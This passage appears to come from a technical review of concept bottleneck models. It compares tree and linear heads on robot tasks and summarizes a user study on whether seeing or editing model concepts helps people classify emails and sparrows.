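The linear head did slightly better on Fruits-Snacks, where the robot puts food away in a fixed order and rarely needs information about earlier steps. The tree did better on the other three tasks. One likely reason is that the same skill can be right at several stages of a task, and a tree can give each stage its own leaf, while a linear head has only one weighted sum for the skill. The large difference on Coffee is uncertain because the tree's completion rate had a standard deviation of 17 points between runs.

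The tree is also easier to follow on the simpler tasks, where a decision takes three or four questions. The linear head has 16 to 19 nonzero weights per skill, some of them for concepts from the previous step. On Coffee, though, a decision takes almost six of the tree's 55 questions, and the tree uses about as many concepts as the linear head. Allowing a depth of 10 raised completion to 58.6 percent but made the tree larger.

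The linear head, however, was hardly sparse, and on Heat-Bread and Cola it used every concept on the list. Wen and colleagues tested how many concepts it needed by keeping only the most important ones and blocking the rest. It needed seven on Fruits-Snacks, about 12 on Cola and nearly all 11 on Heat-Bread. A linear head refitted on a shorter list might have needed fewer, so the comparison probably overstates how many fewer concepts the tree needs.

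The tree passes no gradient back, but training on the task still affects the concept scores. While the concept layer is being trained, a temporary linear classifier predicts the next skill from its scores, and the classifier's errors also change the layer. Raising the weight of these errors from 0 to 1 increased completion on Coffee from 44.0 to 80.4 percent, using the best tree depth for each weight. On Cola, the same change reduced completion from 90.0 to 75.1 percent. Wen and colleagues think too much weight distorts the concepts on easier tasks. The gain on Coffee could come from scores that describe the scene better or from leakage, and completion rates can't distinguish the two.

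The tree makes some mistakes easy to locate. In one Heat-Bread example, the bread was already in the microwave, but the tree's output was to open the door instead of closing it. The score for "bread inside microwave" was 0.555, just below the tree's threshold of 0.578. Setting the score to 1 changed the output to closing the door. To identify the concept to correct, the method compares the path that led to the mistake with the closest path that ends in the right skill, and picks the concept tested where the two paths split.

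This works only if someone knows the right skill. It finds the concept that would change the answer, which may not be the one the encoder got wrong, so a person still has to check the picture. The thresholds can also be hard to interpret. In a Fruits-Snacks example, the tree treats the cabinet door as open when its score is above 0.29. As with the soft splits in mixed concept bottleneck models, the result of such a split may depend on more than whether the door is open.

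### Do concepts help people decide?

*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* reports two experiments on whether people make better decisions with a concept model's help. In the final samples, 363 people judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent, and 342 decided which of two sparrow species a photograph showed. Emails were familiar to people and the sparrows were not, but sparrow concepts such as "striped chest" were easy to see in the photographs, whereas email concepts such as "time pressure" were partly a matter of opinion.

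Each model used six concepts. The researchers assigned every participant to one of four groups. One group had no help, and another saw only the model's predicted class. A third also saw which concepts the model had detected, and the fourth could change those concepts and see the new prediction. Everyone classified ten items, chosen so that the model was right on eight and wrong on two. The researchers didn't tell participants after each answer whether it was correct. The table shows the participants' accuracy.

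| Help | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Predicted class | 81% | 79% |
| Predicted class and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Predicted class and concepts they could change | 83% | 83% |

With the emails, all three kinds of help improved accuracy, and the differences among them were not statistically significant. But seeing the concepts helped people reject the model's wrong predictions. In those cases, participants who saw fixed concepts were right 68 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent for those who saw only the predicted class.

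With the sparrows, only the two groups that saw concepts were significantly more accurate than the group without help. But they were not significantly more accurate than the group that saw only the predicted class, so the experiment doesn't establish that concepts added anything for participants as a whole. The best group also scored only three points above the 80 percent anyone would have gotten by always accepting the model's prediction.

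The clearest benefit came when people changed concepts. In the sparrow experiment, participants changed 33 percent of the concepts the model had got wrong and only 5 percent of those it had got right. They were correct on 88 percent of the photographs where they changed something and on 79 percent of the others. In the email experiment, participants changed 22 percent of the wrong concepts and 9 percent of the right ones, but this did not make them more accurate.

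About a third of the people who could change concepts never did. Leaving them out raises the fourth group's accuracy on sparrows to 86 percent, significantly above the 79 percent accuracy of people who saw only the predicted class (p = 0.049). The people who chose to interact may have been more motivated, although leaving out the others made no difference in the email experiment. The sparrow groups may also differ in other ways, because the researchers excluded 38 percent of the participants, mostly for failing attention checks, and most of those who failed had been working without help.

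People who changed concepts agreed less that the model could do the task better than a human novice, compared with those who saw only its predictions. The two groups' overall trust scores did not differ significantly. Seeing the model's mistakes may have made those who changed concepts more cautious, which could be appropriate for a model that was wrong on one item in five.

Both models had a linear head, a logistic regression with one weight per concept, which the researchers trained on the true concepts. On screen, six coloured boxes marked the concepts as detected or not, next to the predicted class. The study tests whether people benefit from seeing and changing concepts, but provides little evidence about whether they can read a head. The concepts had only two values during training, so an additive head could not have learned anything at those values that a linear head could not. Curves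 over graded concepts would need a separate test in which participants see the plots.

Trees would need one too, because changing a concept has a different effect in a tree. In a linear head, adding a striped chest always moves the score in the same direction by the same amount. In a tree, it does nothing if the current path has no question about the chest, and otherwise it can send the bird to a different set of questions. People might find this confusing, or they might do better because they can see from the path which few concepts to check. The study also used only six concepts and two species, so it doesn't show how people would cope with the 112 concepts and 200 species that Schwartz and colleagues built their tree for.
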